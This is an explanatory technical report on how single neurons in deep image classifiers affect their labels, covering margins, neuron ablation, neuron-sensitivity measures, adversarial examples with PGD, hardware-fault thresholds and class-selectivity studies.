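# Single neurons and misclassification in deep image classifiers

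## How an image classifier turns neuron activations into a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "airliner" or "ski resort". Deep image classifiers do this with an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Each layer is made up of neurons, which take in numbers from the previous layer and each output a result, called an activation. A classifier has thousands of neurons. Researchers have long tried to work out what individual neurons contribute, and some have studied more specifically how far the label depends on one neuron and whether changing one or a few is enough to make the label wrong.

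### Where the labels come from

The list of labels comes with the dataset, and three datasets matter most here. The best known is ImageNet, in the version used for an annual competition from 2010 on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and used crowd workers to check them. Each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000 object categories, and no category contains another. Places365 has 365 labels for kinds of scene, such as "airfield" or "ski resort". ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs and Places365 has 1.80 million, according to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which used both. CIFAR-10 is much smaller and takes much less computation to work with. It has 60,000 colour images of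 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

### From pixels to logits

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, an image classifier designed for ImageNet. The network receives a colour image of 224×224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Its first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a 3×3 window with 27 weights, one for each colour at each of its nine positions, plus a constant. As the window slides across the image, the network multiplies the pixel values under it by the weights, then adds up the products and the constant. Each filter therefore produces a map of 224×224 numbers, which are high where the image matches the pattern in the weights. A network that works this way is called a convolutional network.

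The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number in the map with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: f(x) = max(0, x). ReLU was originally attractive because it speeds up training. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that networks with ReLU train several times faster than networks with the older S-shaped functions. ReLU also matters for the study of single neurons because it means an activation can be exactly zero but never negative.

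Papers differ in what they count as one neuron. Krizhevsky and colleagues count 650,000 neurons in their network, AlexNet, because they include every position in every map, although its five convolutional layers have only 1,376 filters in total. Most studies of single neurons treat a filter and its whole map as one neuron, and call it a unit, filter or channel. This report uses "neuron" in that sense from here on.

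The second layer works like the first, except that its filters slide over the 64 maps instead of the three colours. Every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps. VGG-16 uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each 2×2 block and so halves the height and width. The number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512. After 13 convolutional layers and five pooling steps, the network has produced 512 maps of 7×7 numbers, each of which depends on a large region of the original image.

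The penultimate layer is the last layer of neurons before the class scores. In VGG-16 it has 4,096 neurons, each of which outputs a single number rather than a map. Many later networks get single numbers from maps more directly by global average pooling, which averages each map over all its positions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as changing the height and width of each channel to 1. In ResNet-50, 2,048 maps of 7×7 become 2,048 numbers, so each penultimate activation is the average strength of one filter's response across the image.

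The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations and adding a constant. The weights for all classes form a matrix, usually written W. The label is the class with the largest logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but it keeps their order, so it doesn't change the label.

### The network families

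Most of the founding experiments on single neurons date from 2018 to 2020 and used convolutional networks from four families. AlexNet, the oldest, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every number in the previous layer. VGG networks are deeper, with 16 or 19 layers of weights, and use only small filters. Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side in each layer and stack the resulting maps. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced them with a network called GoogLeNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNets, which have shortcut connections that carry the input of a few layers past those layers and add it to their output. These connections made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers.

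Vision transformers have a different design. The one in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels (other sizes also work) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Attention layers mix information between patches, and small fully connected blocks process each patch separately. An extra "classification token" passes through the network with the patches, and the logits are computed from its final state. In these models, "neurons" usually means the units inside the fully connected blocks, which use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that lets slightly negative values through.

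Adding up the layers listed in these papers gives a rough size for each network's ImageNet version, which always has 1,000 classes.

| Network | Neurons, roughly | Numbers that feed the logits |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9,600 | 4,096 |
| VGG-16 | 12,400 | 4,096 |
| VGG-19 | 13,700 | 4,096 |
| GoogLeNet (Inception) | 7,300 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,700 | 2,048 |
| ViT-Base (vision transformer) | 36,900 | 768 |

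Versions for smaller datasets can be narrower. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with 512 penultimate neurons instead of 4,096. The older families are also still in use. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) compared three ResNets and VGG-16 at identifying star clusters in images of the Andromeda galaxy, and ResNet-50 performed best overall.

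### A label depends on a margin

A toy network with two classes, "airplane" and "truck", illustrates the last step. Its three penultimate neurons are named "wing", "wheel" and "sky" for convenience, though real neurons have no names and many do not match any single word. For one photograph of an airplane, the numbers are as follows.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for airplane | Weight for truck | Contribution to the margin |
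|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| wheel | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| sky | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |

The airplane logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 2.9, and the truck logit is 1.2. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival, which here is 1.7. After softmax, this margin corresponds to a probability of about 85% for "airplane". Adding 10 to both logits would change neither the label nor the probabilities, because both depend only on the difference between the logits. Each neuron's contribution to the margin, shown in the last column, is its activation times the difference between its two weights. With 1,000 classes there are 999 margins, one per rival, and the label changes if any of them falls below zero.

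There are two direct ways to intervene on a neuron. The first is to remove it, called ablation, by fixing its output at a constant and running the rest of the network as before. The constant is usually zero or the neuron's average activation. Researchers use the average because zero may be an odd value for a neuron that is nearly always active. For a neuron that outputs a map, they set every value in the map to the constant. Bau and colleagues use zero and do not retrain the network afterwards, so it cannot learn to compensate for the loss.

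The second is to push the neuron, adding some amount to its activation and again leaving everything else alone. Suri and Evans define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest push that changes the label.

In the toy network, the two tests give different results for the same neuron. Removing "wing" lowers the margin by 3.0 and changes the label to "truck". Removing "wheel" raises the margin to 3.5, further favoring the correct label, so the neuron is harmless by the ablation test. But raising its activation from 1.5 to 3.0 lowers the margin to −0.1, which also changes the label to "truck". Removing "sky" leaves a margin of 1.2, so the label stays the same. Lowering its activation would change the label only below −2.4, which no image can produce because ReLU outputs are never negative.

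As in that last case, a researcher who intervenes directly can set a neuron to a value that never occurs in practice. Changing the image and letting the neuron's activation change as a result avoids this problem, but it is less precise because it affects many neurons at once. Changing many neurons together can also make the label easier to change. In the toy network, lowering "wing" by 0.5, raising "wheel" by 0.6 and lowering "sky" by 0.5 brings the margin to −0.02, though none of these shifts would change the label on its own.

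### Changing the image: adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They called the resulting images adversarial examples and made one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet labels several of their altered photographs "ostrich", though the photographs look unchanged to a person. Across 64 such examples, pixel values typically changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

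The effect of a change to an image depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. With handwritten digits, the same researchers found that random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

To compare attacks, researchers fix a limit on the total change to the pixels. Two measures of change are common.

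- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. It allows a large change in a few places or a small change everywhere.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. It allows every value to change, as long as none changes by more than the limit.

With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Suri and Evans use an L2 limit of 0.5 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and limits of 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly across them changes each by about 0.009. Under the L-infinity limit, each value can change by up to 0.031. The two limits therefore permit quite different images, and a network that withstands attacks under one may fail under the other.

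The standard way to search within a limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it, using the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss goes up. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full permitted size in that direction. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

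$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and α the step size. Π is the projection that gives the method its name, and it moves any pixel value outside the limit back to the edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a step size of 2 and either 7 or 20 steps.

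The search starts from a random point within the limit because the loss has many separate peaks and a single climb finds only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The evidence is good, but only a successful search is conclusive, because it produces an actual adversarial example. When PGD fails, one may still exist.

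The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images, a defence known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that one-step attacks underestimate how vulnerable a network is, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

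### The puzzle

An image classifier can usually lose any one neuron with little effect on its accuracy, but an attack aimed at a single neuron can still make it mislabel an image. Bau and colleagues removed 20 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, choosing the 20 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, and removing any one neuron usually lowers it even less. Suri and Evans found that PGD, under the L-infinity limit, changed the label of 99.9% of the images they tried on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. When they aimed the attack at a single penultimate-layer neuron for each image, it succeeded on 34% of CIFAR-10 images and 98% of ImageNet images.

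## How far one neuron must move to change the label

An attack aimed at a single neuron needs to know how far to push it. For neuron i and image x, Suri and Evans write neuron sensitivity, the smallest push that changes the label, as

$$\Delta(i,x) = \underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\,\{\,|\delta| \;:\; D(x) \neq \tilde{D}^{i}_{\delta}(x)\,\}$$

D(x) is the network's label for the image, and D̃ is the label from the same network with δ added to neuron i's output. Δ is positive if the neuron's output must rise to change the label and negative if it must fall. The name is slightly confusing, because a large Δ means an insensitive neuron. The definition also compares the new label with the network's original label, not the correct one, so if the network has already mislabelled an image, the smallest change that alters the label may well correct it.

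Δ is defined for each pair of neuron and image, so a neuron has one value of Δ per image. Suri and Evans rank neurons by averaging these values over the whole dataset. The definition does not involve pixels, so Δ does not depend on any particular attack or limit on pixel changes.

### The formula for the penultimate layer

Simple algebra gives Δ for a neuron in the penultimate layer, because only a weighted sum separates it from the logits. Let z_i be the neuron's activation, W[i,k] its weight to class k, and l_k the logit of class k. Adding δ to z_i adds δW[i,k] to each logit. If y is the current label and r a rival, the margin between them becomes

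$$(l_y - l_r) - \delta\,(W[i,r] - W[i,y])$$

This reaches zero, and the two classes tie, at

$$\delta_r = \frac{l_y - l_r}{W[i,r] - W[i,y]}$$

Shifting the neuron's activation slightly beyond δ_r changes the label. The numerator of δ_r is the original margin, which is positive, so the sign of the denominator determines the direction of the shift. The activation must rise if the neuron's weight to the rival is larger than its weight to the current label, and fall if it is smaller. If the two weights are equal, no change to this neuron can favor that rival over the current label.

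Suri and Evans write the formula for one rival class, but each rival has its own δ_r. Δ is the smallest δ_r, in absolute size, that the neuron can reach. The rival that determines Δ is not always the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails by 1.5 and a third class by 3.0, and a neuron's weights are 0.1 to the current label, 0.2 to the runner-up and 0.6 to the third class. The neuron would have to rise by 15 to make the runner-up win, but only by 6 to make the third class win. *MCEL* (2026), which is about networks that tolerate internal errors, also measures the margin to every other class, because several may have scores close to the winner's.

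A wide margin protects a label only if the weights aren't proportionally large. Multiplying all the weights and constants in the last step by ten makes every margin ten times wider but leaves every Δ unchanged. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the general rule that a label can flip only if the change in the winning logit and the largest change in any other logit add up to at least the margin. The paper applies this rule to altered images, but the proof uses only the logits, so the rule also holds for a pushed neuron. Some experimental evidence also suggests that wide margins help. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites work by Wasim and colleagues in which initializing the last layer differently widened the margins of image classifiers and made them less sensitive to faulty activations.

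### Pushing a neuron and removing it

Suppose an image has logits of 8.0 for its current label y, 6.5 for a and 5.0 for b. The margin is 1.5 over a and 3.0 over b. Neurons i and j in the penultimate layer behave differently.

| | Neuron i | Neuron j |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 5 |
| Weights to y, a and b | 0.10, 0.40, −0.20 | 0.5, 0.1, 0 |
| Change at which a ties with y | +5 | −3.75 |
| Change at which b ties with y | −10 (out of reach) | −6 (out of reach) |
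| Logits of y, a and b after removal | 7.8, 5.7, 5.4 | 5.5, 6.0, 5.0 |
| Label after removal | y | a |

ReLU activations cannot go below zero, so neuron i can fall by at most 2 and neuron j by at most 5. Neither fall is enough to change the label to b. The remaining valid changes give a Δ of +5 for neuron i and −3.75 for neuron j. The code that Suri (2020) released for the experiments treats activations as non-negative and takes the smallest valid change.

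Setting a neuron to zero is the same as choosing δ = −z_i. Putting this into the expression for the margin shows that ablation changes the label only if, for at least one rival r,

$$z_i\,(W[i,y] - W[i,r]) > l_y - l_r$$

The left side is the neuron's contribution to the margin. Neuron j contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 to the margin over a, which is more than the total margin of 1.5, so removing it changes the label to a. Neuron i contributes −0.6, so removing it widens the margin over a to 2.1, but raising its activation by slightly more than 5 changes the label to a.

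For a ReLU neuron in the penultimate layer, setting the activation to zero tests every possible decrease at once. Each margin changes linearly with the activation, so if a partial decrease makes y lose to another class, y still loses at zero. But the test doesn't cover increases, so neurons like i pass it however small their Δ. Replacing the activation with its average, by contrast, raises it if the neuron is below average for the image.

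In some real networks, removing one neuron is often enough to change the label. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) studied the mistakes of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Setting the single top-scoring penultimate neuron to zero corrected the label for 26% of them. However, this network was unusual because the researchers had retrained its final layer so that each class used an average of only about 39 neurons instead of all 2,048. With so few neurons, each one is likely to contribute more of the margin. The network's accuracy was also only 57.65%.

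### Deeper layers

A change to a neuron in an earlier layer passes through more ReLUs, which switch on or off as the change grows. The margin is therefore a piecewise linear function of the change and can cross zero more than once. No simple formula gives the crossing point, so researchers have to search for it or approximate it.

Engineers who study hardware faults have gone furthest in working out how far a neuron's output must move to change the label. Electromagnetic interference, temperature changes or ageing can corrupt a number inside a chip, and these engineers want to know how large the error can be before the label changes. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) calculates which changes in each neuron's output would alter the label. In its tiny example network, the label changes if one neuron's output falls by more than 5.39.

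For the last layer they use algebra like that above. For an earlier neuron, they first add a huge error of plus or minus 10,000 and compute a gradient to see whether the winning logit's lead still responds to the neuron. They skip the neuron if the lead is unresponsive for nearly all images. Otherwise they search between −500,000 and 500,000 for the threshold, locating it to within 0.05. This takes an average of 9.1 runs of the network per neuron. To test the thresholds, they flipped random bits in the neurons' outputs. The thresholds correctly predicted the effect on the label at least 99.9% of the time, in networks ranging from small ones for handwritten digits to a VGG-16 with 100 classes.

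This search is too slow for large networks. In *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) try only powers of two, from 1/1,024 to 1,024, which reduces the search to about six runs per neuron but locates each threshold only roughly. They count every position in every map as a neuron, so their ResNet-34 has 3.4 million neurons. Analysing all of them on 100 images took 16 days on one GPU, and analysing a sample took 37 minutes. They also shifted whole maps. The network has only 8,512 of these, and analysing them took 2.3 days.

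A weakness of their method is that it skips a neuron if the gradient is zero after a push of 1. A zero gradient means that a slightly larger push would make no difference, but a much larger one could still switch on a ReLU further along. Ahmadilivani and colleagues criticize purely gradient-based methods for missing the effects of large changes. In their tests, the estimated chance that a fault would change the label was within one percentage point of the true figure on average. That is accurate enough for their purpose, but the tests compare averages over whole channels, so they don't show that each neuron's threshold is right.

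The alternative is to use the gradient to estimate the distance directly. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines a margin at any hidden layer by treating that layer's activations as if they were the input. The margin is the distance the activations have to move, all together, before two classes tie. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) approximates this distance by assuming that the logits change in straight lines, since computing the exact distance to a curved boundary is intractable. Applied to one neuron, the same approximation is

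$$\delta_r \approx \frac{l_y - l_r}{\partial l_r/\partial z_i - \partial l_y/\partial z_i}$$

In the penultimate layer, the gradients are the weights, so this estimate becomes the exact formula. In earlier layers, it is reliable only for changes too small to switch any later ReLU on or off. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) used a more accurate iterative search to measure distances between images and the boundary, but found it computationally infeasible in hidden layers because they have so many dimensions. A search along one neuron has only one dimension and takes little computation. The fault studies require a lot of computation because there are so many neurons.

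Small shifts in many neurons add up, so the distance for a whole layer can be far smaller than any single neuron's Δ. Suppose a penultimate layer has 512 neurons, the difference between a neuron's weights to the two leading classes is the same for all of them, and none is stopped at zero. If they all move together, each has to move only 1/512 as far as one neuron would alone.

The closest work from 2026 mostly measures whole layers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) defines how much a layer's activations must change as a whole to produce a given change in the output. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) injects faults into one layer at a time in five convolutional networks, repeats each test 50 times and records the average loss of accuracy. This average helps identify layers that need protection, but it doesn't distinguish a layer with a few very sensitive neurons from one with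 many moderately sensitive ones.

A vision transformer's logits are also weighted sums, so the exact formula applies without a search to the numbers that feed them, of which ViT-Base has 768. These numbers can fall below zero, so setting one to zero no longer tests every possible fall. Neurons inside the transformer's blocks still require a search or an approximation, and DeepVigor+ leaves transformers to future work.

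### Putting neurons on a common scale

A rise of 5 is large for a neuron that rarely exceeds 1 but small for one that often reaches 50. The units are also arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves every image's label unchanged but makes the neuron's Δ ten times larger. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* makes the same point about whole layers. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide a layer's margin by the total variance of its activations.

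Suri and Evans instead scale each neuron separately, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activation over the dataset:

$$\frac{\Delta(i,x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Dividing by σ makes sense because it expresses the push in units of the neuron's ordinary variation. Subtracting μ is harder to justify, because μ is a level of activation and Δ is a change in activation. Suppose neuron i from the example has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. It has to rise from 2 to 7, which is 3.3 standard deviations, but the formula gives (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2. With the same mean and standard deviation, a Δ of 2 would score 0 and a Δ of 0.1 would score about −1.3. Ranking by absolute value, as Suri's code does when it selects neurons to prune, would then rank the neuron with a Δ of 2 as more sensitive, even though it needs the longer push. Using Δ/σ would avoid this and is simpler.

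Scaling also identifies neurons that probably cannot change by their Δ in practice. ReLU activations have no upper limit, but real images do not produce arbitrarily high ones. When Suri and Evans ranked the 512 penultimate neurons of a VGG-19 from most to least sensitive, those after roughly the 400th had almost no variance across the dataset. The formula still gives each of these neurons a Δ, but no image is likely to move them that far.

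### Sensitive neurons in VGG-19

Suri and Evans compared the scaled values in an ordinary VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 with those in an adversarially trained one. The two distributions are similar. Most neurons in both networks have moderate or low values, so an attacker has many sensitive neurons to choose from. In a third network, trained to raise Δ, nearly all neurons have high values.

This is surprising, because the adversarially trained network is much harder to fool. PGD under the L-infinity limit changed its label on 50.7% of images, about half the ordinary network's rate. If single neurons need to move about as far as before, the protection probably comes from something else, and the obvious explanation is that altered pixels move the neurons less. But Δ alone is weak evidence, because the comparison covers one architecture and one dataset and uses the questionable scaling described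 above. Adversarial training also sets more activations to zero, which changes the means and standard deviations used in that scaling.

### A different measure with the same name

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how far attacks actually move neurons. They also call their quantity neuron sensitivity, but it is almost the reverse of Δ. They take N images x and their adversarial versions x′, and compute for each neuron m

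$$S_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert F_m(x_n) - F_m(x'_n)\rVert_1$$

F_m is the neuron's map and d is the number of positions in it, so S is the average size of the change per position when the attacked image replaces the clean one. If a neuron has a single output that goes from 2.0 to 2.6 on one image and from 1.0 to 0.8 on another, its S is 0.4. A sensitive neuron has a large S but a small Δ. S also depends on the attack used to alter the images, whereas Δ involves no attack.

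| | Suri and Evans (Δ) | Zhang and colleagues (S) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One neuron, directly | The image, and through it many neurons |
| What it measures | Distance needed to change the label | Distance the neuron moves under attack |
| Sensitive neurons have | Small values | Large values |
| Layers | Exact formula for the penultimate layer only | Any layer |

Results from Zhang and colleagues support the idea that adversarial training keeps neurons steadier. They used PGD to attack VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. To compare layers, they divided the change in each neuron's map by the size of the map on the clean image. In the last convolutional layer, before ReLU, this ratio was 1.88 in an ordinary network and 0.66 in an adversarially trained one. Three layers earlier, it was 1.18 and 0.42. The ratio grew between these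 layers in both networks, but it was about a third as large in the adversarially trained one.

The ratio rises sharply after each ReLU, for example from 1.88 to 15.83 in the ordinary network's last convolutional layer. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as ReLU does, can never increase the difference between two numbers, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ReLU amplifies errors. A more likely explanation for much of the rise is that ReLU sets most of the clean map to zero, which makes the ratio's denominator much smaller.

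A neuron can move a lot under attack without causing the wrong label. If its weights to the two competing classes are equal, its movement doesn't change the margin between them. Zhang and colleagues ranked penultimate-layer neurons by S and by how much each contributed to the logit of the wrong class the attacker targeted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and 200 classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. Neurons that move further tend to contribute more to the wrong label, but the relationship is too weak to identify the responsible neurons from their movement alone.

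## What happens when one neuron is removed

Ablation is a simpler test than neuron sensitivity because there is no threshold to find. A researcher removes a neuron, runs the test images again and counts how many labels are now wrong. Two studies from 2018 seemed to disagree about neurons that respond mainly to one class. In the first, these neurons were no more important than others. In the second, removing just one of them lowered the accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points.

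### Networks that memorise their training images

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them image by image. The researchers trained three kinds of network this way, a small fully connected one for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

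They then removed neurons cumulatively, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images as more were removed. They used training images because a network that has learned random labels has learned nothing useful for classifying new images. In the two convolutional networks, they removed neurons only from the last three layers. Accuracy started near 100% in every network but fell faster in those that had memorised shuffled labels, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also added random noise to all the neurons at once, which again lowered accuracy more in the memorising networks.

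Their rough explanation is that a memorising network must store separate information for each image, so it uses more of its capacity. Removing a neuron at random is then more likely to destroy information the network depends on.

Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. The networks had the same architecture but differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that were most accurate on new images tolerated the removal of neurons better than the five least accurate. However, the researchers deliberately varied the learning rate to get a wide range of results, and it could affect both accuracy and tolerance of removal without one causing the other.

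Networks' tolerance of neuron removal tracks their accuracy on new images closely enough to help in choosing training settings. In another 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 different settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.914. When Morcos and colleagues used tolerance of removal to choose among 48 settings, the chosen network was on average only about one percentage point less accurate than the best available. They removed neurons in random order, so these results don't depend on a researcher's choice of neurons.

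### Class selectivity

To find out which neurons matter, Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure from neuroscience. Class selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to its favourite class than to the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on images of the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes. If a neuron outputs a map, its activation on an image is the average over the map's positions. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

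Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and measured the damage as the rise in loss on the whole test set. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less than others. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

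Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such neurons could mislead researchers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) presented the result to a wider audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, on the website of their employer, DeepMind. They wrote that "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, are no more important than "confusing" neurons that respond to a burger, a giraffe and a house. The web article treats "selective" and "interpretable" as the same thing. In their paper, Morcos and colleagues were more careful, noting that they had measured selectivity for classes but not for features that several classes might share.

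### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removal test a few months later but measured the results separately for each class. Their main measure is the class accuracy drop, the fall in accuracy on images of one class when a neuron is removed. In a network with 365 classes, each neuron has 365 class accuracy drops. They removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, the scene dataset.

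One neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom". Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, a neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Accuracy fell mostly on classes in which the pattern the neuron responds to is common.

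The overall drop in accuracy hides these losses because, when every class has the same number of test images, it is the average of the class drops. The 23 points lost on youth hostels therefore add only 23/365 = 0.06 points to the overall drop. Suppose removing neuron A lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing neuron B lowers accuracy by half a point on every class. The overall drop is 0.14 points for A and 0.5 points for B. By this measure, B is more than three times as important as A, even though one class depends on A.

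This largely reconciles the two studies. Zhou and colleagues confirmed in their own AlexNet that removing a more selective neuron tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but they found that it tends to reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Both teams also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique, leaves less class-specific information in each neuron.

Averaging explains less when there are only 10 classes. A 50-point loss on one CIFAR-10 class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be easy to notice, yet Morcos and colleagues found the strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues did not test 10-class networks. The selective neurons in those networks may have had backups, so that removing any one of them barely lowered accuracy even on its own class.

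### How large a drop chance alone can produce

Zhou and colleagues summarise each neuron by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes in any class. The drops for the 365 classes are noisy, so the largest will be fairly large even if the neuron has nothing to do with any particular class. Removing a neuron shifts the margins of many images slightly, and images with narrow margins can change label, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. A class can therefore end up with several fewer correctly labelled images by chance.

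Suppose that removing a neuron changes whether the predicted label is correct on 4% of images, chosen at random, and that gains and losses are equally likely. Overall accuracy then stays the same on average, but the change in accuracy for a class with n test images still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.04/n).

| Test set | Images per class | Standard deviation for one class | Typical largest loss in any class |
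|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 50 | 2.8 points | 10 points |
| Places, 365 classes | 200 | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| Places, 365 classes | 100 | 2.0 points | 6 points |

Places has two rows because Zhou and colleagues report 200 validation images per class, while Bau and colleagues report 100 for Places365. On ImageNet, one or two of the 1,000 classes would lose at least 10 points by chance, so a drop of that size would mean little by itself. The losses of 15, 23 and 50 points on Places are far too large to be due to chance. They are still too large even if Zhou and colleagues picked their examples from all 256 neurons in the layer, because the largest chance loss among all 93,440 neuron-class pairs would be about 6 or 7 points with 200 images per class, and about 10 with 100.

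The 4% is an assumption, and if the true figure is higher, chance would normally produce larger losses. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Chance could explain this only if removing a typical neuron changed whether roughly a quarter of all images were classified correctly, or an eighth with 100 images per class, which seems unlikely.

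Two of Zhou and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on any assumed percentage. In the first, they rotated the layer's activations so that each new axis was a random blend of all the neurons, set one axis to zero, and rotated everything back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a real neuron did. Chance inflates the largest drop in both cases, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

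In the second, they tried to predict which class would suffer most from a neuron's removal, using only information about what the neuron responds to. They trained a simple classifier on neurons from three AlexNets and tested it on neurons from two others. Its predictions were right 38% to 39% of the time, depending on the information used. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, which suggests that the worst-hit class is not just a matter of luck.

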